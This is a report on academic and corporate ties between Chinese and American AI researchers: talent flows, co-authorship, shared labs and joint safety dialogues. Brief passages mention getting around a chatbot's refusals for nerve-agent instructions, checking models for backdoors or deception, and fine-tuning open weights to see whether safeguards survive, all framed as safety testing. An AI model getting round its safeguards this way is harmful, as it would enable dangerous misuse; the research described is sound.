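# Academic and industrial ties between Chinese and American AI researchers, and their effect on joint work in AI ethics and safety

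## Who belongs to the two research communities, and what counts as joint work?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and their researchers have a long shared history. Many Chinese researchers took their doctorates at American universities, and Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Researchers in both countries send papers to the same conferences and download each other's published models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. The two governments have worked together far less and largely treat AI as a field of rivalry.

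Some of these researchers study the harm AI can do, and their ties might matter most in that work. A tie is a relation between people or institutions. A professor in California and a colleague in Shanghai who met as students have one, even if they never write anything together. If they design a test that detects when a model is deceiving its users, they have done joint work. The test will have an effect only if a company runs it before a release or a regulator requires it, and neither professor controls that.

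### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics is work on how AI should treat people, including questions of fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. A typical question is whether a program that screens loan applicants rejects women more often than men with the same income and repayment record. AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including harm from misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. A safety researcher might ask whether someone with no training in chemistry can get around a chatbot's refusals and obtain usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

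Institutions do not keep to this division. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies responsible for reducing AI risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes some institutes that work mainly on privacy violations, bias and harmful content, much of which falls under ethics as defined above. Others concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as AI-enabled attacks on power grids or systems that escape human control.

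Translation adds a further difficulty. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains, and it also appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018, before today's AI safety community took shape. Even "loss of control" has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, according to CISS, a security think tank at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

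Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some Western policy researchers think that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging, but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that they still differ fundamentally. The tests that Chinese institutions run partly support both views. Singer and colleagues found that these institutions check whether a model would advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, much as Western testers do, but also whether it produces output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. An American and a Chinese laboratory can therefore both report a "safety evaluation" after testing quite different things.

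### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

People use these three words loosely, and Bucknall and colleagues concede that scholars have not agreed on what they mean. Their own definitions are clear enough to work with:

- Coordination: several parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, and then pursue those goals independently.
- Collaboration: several parties pursue a shared goal jointly.
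- Cooperation: the wider category that takes in both.

Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses. The statement set up no joint effort to act on that intent. Their example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, lists several such exercises, some of them on models not yet in use.

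The difference is partly that a minister can sign a statement without changing anything at home, while joint testing requires staff, access to models and some openness about methods. Those requirements also create risks that a statement does not. Bucknall and colleagues devote much of their paper to those risks.

Real projects can be harder to classify. Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have built parallel glossaries of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) presents one list by American experts and another by Chinese experts. The two teams chose terms and compared meanings together, so the project is a collaboration, but they did not try to agree on a single definition for each term.

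Another useful distinction is between research and policy cooperation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that research cooperation between the two countries intensified in 2025 and early 2026 while policy cooperation broke down. Its list of meetings and publications is good evidence that research cooperation continued, but weaker evidence that it intensified. The claim about policy is now partly out of date, because the two heads of state agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

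That dialogue is an example of Track 1, diplomats' term for official talks between governments. Track 2 dialogue is unofficial talk between experts who do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas but cannot commit anyone to them. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, and Tsinghua CISS counted 14 rounds by August 2026. The two tracks are not fully separate, particularly on the Chinese side. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who appears in many of these exchanges, is also a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet.

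### Models and trade rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of frontier models changes every few months. Discussion of catastrophic risk is mostly about these models.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models this way. Outside bodies can test these models on their own computers. NIST's AI centre has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

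Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer may distil its own large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model without permission.

Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. The best-known American controls in AI restrict China's access to the advanced chips that developers use to train models. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics may also have to check a planned project against the US Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software.

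### The main institutions

On the Chinese side, universities and state-backed institutes do much of the work that involves foreigners.

- Tsinghua University has two relevant centres. The Institute for AI International Governance, founded in 2020 under Xue Lan, studies how to govern AI and counts Carnegie Mellon and Cambridge among its partners. CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy, dates from 2018. One scholar, Xiao Qian, holds senior posts in both.
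- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-backed research institute.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, also government-backed, does technical research and evaluates models.
- Concordia AI is a social enterprise for AI safety and governance that Brian Tse founded in Beijing. It also has an office in Singapore, according to the event page *AI Governance in Singapore*.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes.

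This report uses CnAISDA's official English name, which its organisers still used in July 2026, in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Some English texts instead translate the Chinese name, as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is the more accurate word, because the body links existing organisations, among them Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It made its debut in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina traces the pairing of "development" with "safety" to Xi Jinping's insistence on balancing development and security.

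The American side has more private money in it.

- The leading companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the country's frontier models and employ many of its safety researchers.
- University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the US government and is industry's main contact there.
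- The Safe AI Forum is an independent organisation that convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists.
- Brookings runs the American half of the Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in June 2025, and now appears on its own website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name follows an executive order by President Trump that renames AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA. Most writing on the subject still uses the name CAISI.

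CAISI and CnAISDA have different roles, although each is its country's version of a national AI safety institute. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in 2025, they found that the network was set up mainly to represent China abroad, and they saw no sign that it would test frontier models itself. Some of its members do test them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* credits CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI with technical research and evaluations, standards work and international cooperation. CAISI does test models, but NIST has tasked it with assessing "adversary" systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and it has examined Chinese models. An American who wants to run a joint test with a Chinese institution would probably do better to approach a member of CnAISDA than the network itself.

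### Affiliation, nationality and place of training

Who counts as a "Chinese" or an "American" researcher depends on whether one goes by birthplace, citizenship or workplace. For example, a professor who was born in China and teaches at an American university might write a paper with a former doctoral student, a Chinese citizen who now works at an institute in Beijing.

This is a US–China paper by affiliation, meaning the institution that each author lists on the paper, because it has at least one author from an institution in each country. It is also a US–China paper by nationality if the professor has become an American citizen, but if she has kept her Chinese citizenship, it is the work of two Chinese nationals. It may hardly be international by place of training, since the student learned research in her American laboratory and the professor may well have earned her own doctorate in the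 United States.

If the student had taken a job in California, a count by affiliation would record the same paper by the same two people as purely American. If he had gone to Singapore, it would be a US–Singapore paper. So a fall in US–China papers could mean that colleagues have stopped working together or only that fewer graduates are going home, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Affiliation shows which institution's funding and rules apply to the work, and it is easy to count because papers list it. Bucknall and colleagues use it to chart the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers. Nationality affects visas and who comes under suspicion, but papers do not record it, so studies often use a proxy, such as the country of a person's first degree. Training helps explain why two researchers know and trust each other.

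Some researchers are hard to assign to either community. Xue Lan is a dean at Tsinghua and also, according to Risk Sciences' *Lan Xue*, an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon. A paper he wrote alone and signed with both addresses would meet the definition of a US–China paper. Company research is also hard to classify when the address on a paper is in China but the employer is American. In 2015, for example, a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks.

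### The part of third countries

Much of the activity described as US–China involves people and places from other countries. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue holds its in-person meetings in third countries (Brookings, 2025), and at least two took place in Munich. China Focus lists five IDAIS meetings since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. None was in the United States. One of the most prominent Western participants, Yoshua Bengio, works in Canada. Singapore's government hosted the 2025 conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries.

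British researchers also have close links with China. The World Internet Conference (2025), a Chinese-run organisation, lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as a lead of its AI safety programme, and he co-directs a China–UK centre for AI ethics and governance. The paper by Bucknall and colleagues, which uses the United States and China as its case study, has 22 authors at British, American, Canadian and French institutions and none at a Chinese one.

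Researchers can sometimes meet in a third country when neither the United States nor China would be a comfortable host. Third-country involvement also makes it easy to overstate the American share of the activity. A programme that a University of Cambridge academic leads with Chinese colleagues is good evidence that Chinese institutions will work with Western safety researchers, but much weaker evidence that an academic at an American university could do the same, given American export controls and funding rules and a different political climate.

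## Where do Chinese and American AI researchers train, and where do they work afterwards?

In the 2010s, leading Chinese AI researchers usually took a first degree in China, moved to the United States for a doctorate and stayed to work. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, estimated that about 2,800 Chinese researchers had published at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, over ten years. About 1,700 of them were working in the United States in 2019, and about a quarter were in China. According to *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nine out of ten Chinese nationals who finished an American AI doctorate up to 2018 stayed in the United States for at least five years.

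A growing share of Chinese researchers never start on this path. Chinese enrolment in American higher education, across all subjects, peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026). The Economist describes causes in both countries. Chinese universities have risen in the world rankings, and programmes such as the Qiming Plan offer returning researchers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. In the United States, funding cuts, visa uncertainty and suspicion of Chinese scientists have unsettled applicants.

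### The newest counts

The most useful figures come from three studies that applied the same method to papers from the NeurIPS conference. MacroPolo took a random sample of papers from NeurIPS 2019 and looked up each author's degrees and employer on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated this for NeurIPS 2022. After MacroPolo closed, The Economist applied the method to the December 2025 conference. In these studies, a "top-tier" researcher is anyone who co-wrote an accepted paper, and a "Chinese" researcher is anyone whose first degree is from a university in China.

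| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and authors in the sample | 175 and 675 | 186 and 867 | 600 and almost 4,000 |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Authors working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Authors working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese graduates who remained in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |
| Share of authors at American institutions who have a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | about 35% |
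| Who did the count | MacroPolo | MacroPolo | The Economist |

Chinese graduates make up a larger share of the American research workforce than they did in 2019, even though the share of them who stay in China has roughly doubled. Their number in the United States has probably grown too, because the conference has grown so much. Scaling the samples up to all accepted papers gives about 800 author entries for Chinese graduates at American institutions in 2019 and almost 4,000 in 2025. These estimates are rough, since they count a person once per paper and the average number of authors per paper has risen from fewer than four to nearly seven. Still, the size of the increase suggests that Chinese researchers have not deserted the United States.

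A conference sample leaves out people who publish little, a problem that has worsened since 2019. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while much of America's best talent now works in companies that keep their research secret. Both facts raise the Chinese share at NeurIPS. The Economist also examined 483 contributors to GPT-5 at OpenAI, one such company, and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list includes people in marketing and design.

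NeurIPS is an even weaker guide to the people who work on AI ethics and safety. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the conference's focus as theoretical advances in neural networks and deep learning. The sample would probably miss a lawyer at Tsinghua who drafts rules on algorithmic discrimination, or a government scientist who tests models and publishes no papers.

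Another 2026 figure seems to show a much sharper break, though it covers all nationalities. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. ThePrint (2026) adds that Zeki, the firm that supplies the index's counts of AI authors and inventors, tracks people outside China. If the migration figure rests on the same data, it may be a poor measure of arrivals from China.

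### Who stays in the United States

Researchers who have already settled may stay even when arrivals fall. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 people in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had a Chinese first degree and were then studying or working at American institutions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, their study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found that six years later 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

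The ten who went to China have had more influence than their number would suggest. Five became professors at leading universities, two founded companies and two took senior posts at large technology firms. Yang Zhilin, one of the founders, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he wrote widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known researchers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. American start-ups now build products on Kimi, so his career has created a two-way tie, though a commercial one.

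The Economist found that among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. This finding and the Carnegie result can both be right because they cover different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals who were already in the United States in 2019, whether or not they kept publishing. The Economist's 2025 figure covers anyone who published that year, including younger people and those with degrees from Britain or Singapore. It leaves out researchers who joined secretive American companies and stopped publishing, so it overstates how common returning is. Most of the older group has probably stayed, and newer graduates probably return more often.

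The Carnegie sample is small and excludes everyone who arrived after 2019. It classifies institutions by the location of their headquarters, so an employee of an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as working at an American institution. Six years may also be too short to capture many returns to China. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website that tracks groups of doctoral graduates, suggests that those who go back tend to do so after seven to ten years. This evidence is weak, but it is a reason to repeat the Carnegie study around 2029.

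### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people who wrote the first five papers of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American competitors in January 2025. Zegart and Johnston, researchers at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, took career histories from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications. Of 223 authors, 201 had a known affiliation. Of those 201, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had held an American affiliation at some point, and 31 of them had spent just one year in the United States.

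In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, down from 55.2% the year before. Johnston and Zegart write that most of their earlier findings have "sharpened", but this central one has hardly changed. The number of authors with an American affiliation rose to 80, about 30% of the 271, compared with 24% before. Johnston and Zegart used a stricter rule for including authors in 2026, so small differences between the two years probably mean little.

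Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave, noting that 70.3% of the internationally mobile DeepSeek authors ended up in China. A sample of DeepSeek authors is a poor way to measure this, because it excludes anyone who took an American doctorate and then joined Google in California. It can show how a Chinese company recruits, but measuring the share of Chinese graduates who stay in the United States requires starting with the graduates, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

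OpenAlex also appears to have merged some of the authors with other people of the same name. The American institutions in the 2025 paper include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a charity for infants and toddlers. The paper also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving several times between China and the United States, although he studied at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in Hangzhou. Such errors would make DeepSeek look more international than it is, so the true share of authors trained wholly in China may be above 53.5%. This fits The Economist's finding that none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China.

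### Joint work after a move

Shared training matters for joint work only if people keep working together once they live in different countries. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) measured this for AI research in general, using publication records from 2000 to 2021. It defined an AI scientist as someone with at least three papers, most of them on AI, and counted a scientist as having moved if the address on their papers changed from one country to the other.

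China and the United States were each other's largest source of incoming AI scientists. A program that infers ancestry from names classed 98.8% of those moving to the United States and 96.0% of those moving to China as Asian. Very few Americans without family roots in Asia seem to take research jobs in China. Personal ties between the two research communities therefore depend heavily on Chinese and Chinese-American researchers, who are also the most exposed when relations between the governments worsen.

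AlShebli and colleagues compared scientists who had moved between the United States and China with scientists in the same country who had not made that move but had similar career lengths, output and citations. Among scientists in China who had come from the United States, 54.45% of later papers had a co-author in the United States, against 2.78% for the comparison group. Among scientists in the United States who had come from China, 42.21% of later papers had a co-author in China, against 1.46% for the comparison group.

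These gaps are very large, but moving may not explain all of them. A scientist who already has partners in the other country is more likely to find a job there, and a paper published soon after a move may report work done before it. The changes over the following ten years give a little more evidence about the effect of moving. For scientists who had moved to China, the share of papers with an American co-author fell from 57% to about 36%, as one would expect if colleagues in China gradually replaced those in the United States. For those who had moved to the United States, the share with a Chinese co-author rose from 45% to 51%. Their Chinese ties may have grown stronger, or they may simply have had more potential partners every year because Chinese AI research was expanding so fast.

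The study also leaves out the most common path, which is going abroad as a student. Someone who left Beijing at 22 with no publications and took a doctorate at Stanford does not count as having moved to the United States, because the study covers only people who had begun to publish in China before they left. The 42.21% figure may therefore not apply to those who left as students, who are the subject of most writing about Chinese talent.

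Studies of other groups have similar findings. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (2025) found that Indians who returned after working abroad kept significantly higher levels of international collaboration, although only 27% of mobile researchers returned. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which covers all fields of science, found that researchers who migrate get slightly more citations from their country of origin than from their destination before the move, and fewer afterwards. Moving to a country evidently makes a researcher's work better known there.

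### How shared training could produce joint work

Four mechanisms could explain why people who trained together keep writing papers together.

- Advisers and students: a doctorate means years of work with one adviser in one laboratory. When the student leaves, the two usually have unfinished papers and shared code, and each knows what the other is good at.
- Methods and language: people from the same laboratory use the same software and the same standards of evidence, and they can argue about a result in the same language. Two groups that have never met may need months to agree on what counts as a failed test.
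- Trust: joint work often means showing a partner results that are embarrassing or unfinished. This matters particularly in safety research, where the result may be a way to break someone's model.
- Knowing whom to write to: a former student in Shanghai can tell an American professor which group is really working on deception in language models, and can introduce her to its head.

AlShebli and colleagues measured only co-authorship. All four mechanisms would produce it, so publication counts cannot separate them. Isolating the effect of advisers, for example, would require checking how many of a mover's later co-authors came from the old laboratory and how many were strangers at the time of the move. Trust is even harder to measure, and none of the talent studies described here tried. Policy writers often treat these links as established. Simon's brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington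 think tank, says that educational exchanges "created professional networks" that support trade, investment and American influence. That is plausible, but it is an assertion about exchanges in general.

The evidence is even weaker for safety research. AlShebli and colleagues studied AI papers as a whole, so their results do not show whether a returned scientist who writes about image recognition with an old adviser would also write with them about loss of control of AI systems. Some safety work is easier to share than ordinary research, since neither side gains from an accident. Other safety work exposes weaknesses in a country's own systems, and researchers may not share it even with old friends.

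### Three careers

Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song all trained in the United States and later took part in joint Chinese-American work on AI safety. It is hard to tell from their careers whether the training led to that work.

Yao studied physics at National Taiwan University and earned doctorates from Harvard in 1972 and the University of Illinois in 1975. He taught at several American universities, finishing at Princeton, where he worked from 1986 to 2004. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2000. He moved to Tsinghua in 2004 and started the "Yao Class", an elite undergraduate programme, in 2005. MacroPolo would not count him as Chinese by origin, because it lists Taiwan separately.

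Zhang earned two degrees at the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate at George Washington University in 1989. He worked in American industry until 1999, when he joined Microsoft's new laboratory in Beijing. He was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu from 2014 to 2019 and founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research in 2020.

Song, a computer security researcher, followed the typical path of Chinese researchers who stay in the United States. She graduated in physics from Tsinghua in 1996, earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2002, taught at Carnegie Mellon, and returned to Berkeley as a professor in 2007.

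Yao, Zhang, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, has all four among its 25 authors. Song and Zhang also co-wrote the Singapore Consensus of 2025.

Their current jobs explain the connections between Yao, Zhang and Song better than their education does. Yao and Zhang have worked at the same university since 2020. Song is a colleague of Russell at Berkeley, where several of the *Science* paper's other authors also were. The three did not meet as students, since Song left Tsinghua eight years before Yao arrived and Zhang studied at neither Tsinghua nor Berkeley. Anyone who wanted senior Chinese signatories for a statement on AI risk in 2023 would probably have approached Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang, the former president of Baidu, wherever they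 had studied.

Their American training may still have mattered, but the record supports only a background role for it in these three cases. Yao spent three decades at American universities, so he could work easily in English and Western organisers knew him or knew of him. The dates are equally consistent, though, with his fame and position having brought him in. Better evidence would be an organiser's account of why a particular person was invited, or a case in which a former adviser and student started a safety project themselves.

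### If more Chinese researchers train at home

If Chinese researchers stopped moving to the United States now, personal links between the two countries' researchers would fade slowly. Most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed are still at American institutions, and AlShebli and colleagues found that scientists who had moved from China to the United States were still writing papers with Chinese partners a decade later. These people could keep many of the existing links going into the 2030s, after which they would begin to retire with fewer successors. Joint research has not collapsed so far, since China was still the main foreign partner of the United States in AI research in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025).

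Chinese students who train at home can also keep up with American research. Returnees teach many of their courses, as Yao's programme at Tsinghua and the five professors in the Carnegie sample show, and students in Beijing and Berkeley read the same papers. But home-trained students lack personal ties to American researchers. A student may know an American professor's work thoroughly and still have no reason to expect a reply to an email. Researchers from the two countries would then have to rely more on meetings such as IDAIS, links between institutes and conferences in third countries to get to know each other.

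China would, however, have more people of its own who could do safety research. Times Higher Education puts the country's AI researchers at 30,000, and The Economist reports that 47% of them are students, against about 30% in the West. How many will choose safety is unknown and depends on whether universities create posts and whether companies and regulators want the results. But a researcher who trained in Beijing and works for a Chinese developer needs no American contact to test its models in Chinese before release, which few outsiders could do.

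Chinese and American testers already differ on what a safety evaluation should include, and their differences could grow if fewer researchers study the subject in both countries.

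## How have companies connected the two communities?

American companies have run AI laboratories in China, and Chinese companies have run them in the United States, so some researchers could work for a company from the other country without moving abroad. The most influential of these laboratories is Microsoft's in Beijing.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Microsoft (1998) announced the laboratory in November 1998. The laboratory had five employees, and Microsoft hoped to have 100 there within a few years. Its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, was known for his work in speech recognition. He planned research on speech, vision, graphics and natural language, and Microsoft promised to work closely with the Chinese government, universities and research institutes. The laboratory has been called Microsoft Research Asia since 2001, according to Microsoft's list of milestones in China.

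Microsoft Research Asia trained interns, funded young scholars and helped universities design courses, as Microsoft Research's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* describes. By 2019 it had set up ten joint laboratories with Chinese universities, according to ITHome (2019), a Chinese technology site. Microsoft counted about 7,000 alumni and more than 5,000 papers by the laboratory's twentieth anniversary in 2018, though the alumni figure probably includes many interns. Baining Guo, a senior scientist there, repeated a claim that over half of China's technology leaders came from the laboratory, but he gave no source.

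Particular careers are better documented. The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters report from August 2026, says alumni are among the senior leaders of DeepSeek and the Chinese computer-vision company SenseTime. Bucknall and colleagues note that Lee later founded 01.AI, which develops open-weight models.

The laboratory's best-known paper is on residual networks, which researchers in both countries took up. A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and by 2015 researchers had found that adding more layers could make a network worse, even on the examples it was trained on. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, changed what each block of layers learns. If x is the block's input and H(x) is the desired output, the block learns only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and the network adds x back. A block with nothing useful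 to add can push F(x) towards zero, which is easier than learning to reproduce its input exactly. Their deepest network for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, had 152 layers, eight times as many as a well-known earlier design. A combination of their networks got 3.57% of the test images wrong and won that year's competition.

The paper is the most cited of the century so far, according to a *Nature* analysis that Victoria Bela reported in the South China Morning Post. The networks behind ChatGPT use the same kind of connection. The four authors soon separated. Kaiming He went to Facebook's AI laboratory and later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while the other three joined or founded Chinese companies. All four could keep using the idea, as could anyone else who read the paper.

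### The laboratory today

Microsoft Research Asia now has staff in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver, according to its *About us* page. The Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver laboratories opened after the United States began restricting AI exports to China. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was seeking visas to move top researchers from Beijing to Canada, which could affect up to 40 people. According to The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver*, Microsoft disputed this and said it would staff Vancouver from its laboratories around the world.

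Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had considered closing the laboratory before deciding to relocate some of its best people. Microsoft did not address questions about this, but it confirms that it offered transfers to staff in China in 2024. The numbers come from unnamed sources. Reuters' sources said that 1,000 engineers across the company received offers and about a third accepted. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported offers to 700 to 800 employees, a figure that TrendForce repeats.

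Many senior engineers went to Chinese universities and companies instead. Cao Ting, a research manager at Microsoft's laboratory, left in July 2025 for Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, according to MGR Online (2025), a Thai news site that cites the South China Morning Post. Ya-Qin Zhang, the IDAIS convener, heads the institute and once ran Microsoft's laboratory.

Microsoft researchers who stayed in Beijing do not have the same access as their American colleagues. The company kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the New York Times report *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024). It also restricts the Beijing laboratory's work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media, and bars the laboratory from hiring or working with people from universities affiliated with China's military.

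Microsoft Research Asia's *Social Computing (Asia)* describes a group at the laboratory that studies AI safety, the evaluation of large models, copyright protection and value alignment, which means getting a model to act in line with human values. The work began with recommendation systems, which researchers found could trap users among people who already agreed with them. In October 2022 the laboratory held a workshop for computer scientists, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers, which led to a project called Value Compass. The project aims to define, evaluate and align the values of AI systems, according to its *Events & Insights*.

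Microsoft Research's later white paper, *Societal AI*, sets out ten research questions. One is how to keep AI systems safe, reliable and controllable as they become more autonomous, and another is how to make them fair across cultures. The work has an American academic link through James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who is one of the laboratory's research collaborators. A list of questions is an early stage of research, however, and is little evidence of whether anyone built a model differently as a result.

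### Baidu, Tencent, Google and Amazon

Baidu opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014 and hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, as chief scientist. The laboratory's best-known product was Deep Speech 2, a 2015 system that used much the same design to recognise English and Mandarin. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, helped build it. Ng left Baidu in 2017, and the laboratory became much less prominent.

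Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, opened a laboratory near Seattle in 2017 under Dong Yu, a speech researcher it had hired from Microsoft. Researchers there were still publishing in 2025.

In December 2017, Google announced an AI centre in Beijing. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor then working at Google, launched it, saying that AI and its benefits "have no borders". She returned to Stanford the following year. Google seems to have wound the centre down within a few years, though the date and reason are hard to establish.

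Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, opened a laboratory in Shanghai in 2018. Zhang Zheng, a professor at NYU Shanghai, led a small group there. Its main public product was the Deep Graph Library, open-source software for training neural networks on graphs. Graphs are data about how things are connected, such as which customers bought which products. In July 2025 Wang Minjie, a scientist at the laboratory, wrote on WeChat that Amazon was disbanding the team.

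Wang attributed the closure to a "strategic adjustment" between China and the United States, according to TechNode's *Amazon to shut down Shanghai AI research lab amid US-China tensions* (2025). OODA Loop's *Amazon closes Shanghai AI research lab in latest cost-cutting move* reports that an Amazon spokesperson spoke only of a "difficult business decision" to eliminate some roles. AFP's *Amazon shuts down Shanghai AI lab* (2025) reports that Amazon confirmed job cuts but not a full closure, although a source with direct knowledge told the news agency that the laboratory had shut.

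Both reasons may be true. Amazon was cutting cloud jobs in the United States that same month, so a small research group in Shanghai would have been at some risk anyway. TechNode describes the laboratory as the cloud division's last one for AI overseas, and tension with China would not explain why the division had already given up the others.

IBM also left. It laid off its remaining research teams in China in August 2024. Caixin Global's *Amazon to Shut Down Shanghai AI Lab Amid Strategic Shift* (2025) puts the job cuts at more than 1,700, while TrendForce puts them at about 1,600. IBM formally closed its Chinese research and development division in early 2025, after 32 years, saying that the division had completed its mission and that the company was moving towards global integration.

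Companies rarely give politics as their reason for closing a laboratory, perhaps because most of them still want to sell in China. Their statements reliably confirm that a laboratory closed but are poor evidence of the reason.

### From shared laboratories to shared models

Papers, code and model weights now connect the two industries more than shared workplaces do. Amazon's laboratory has closed, for example, but anyone can still download the Deep Graph Library. The change is partly due to the closures, but companies have also chosen to publish their models. Meta began releasing its Llama models in 2023, and Alibaba released the first of its Qwen models the same year. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025.

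Companies in each country soon built on the other's releases. Lee's company 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its own Yi models, which it trained from scratch. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train versions of both Llama and Qwen, then published them. The Llama versions combine American and Chinese work, and anyone in either country can use them for free.

People can use a published model without knowing who made it. An American researcher who downloads Qwen learns a good deal about the model but little about the people at Alibaba who built it, and Alibaba may never hear of the researcher.

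### Testing a model without meeting its makers

When a model's weights are open, safety researchers can ask it for dangerous help in many different ways and record the numbers passing between its layers as it answers, to see what happens inside when it refuses. They can also train the model further and check whether its safeguards survive.

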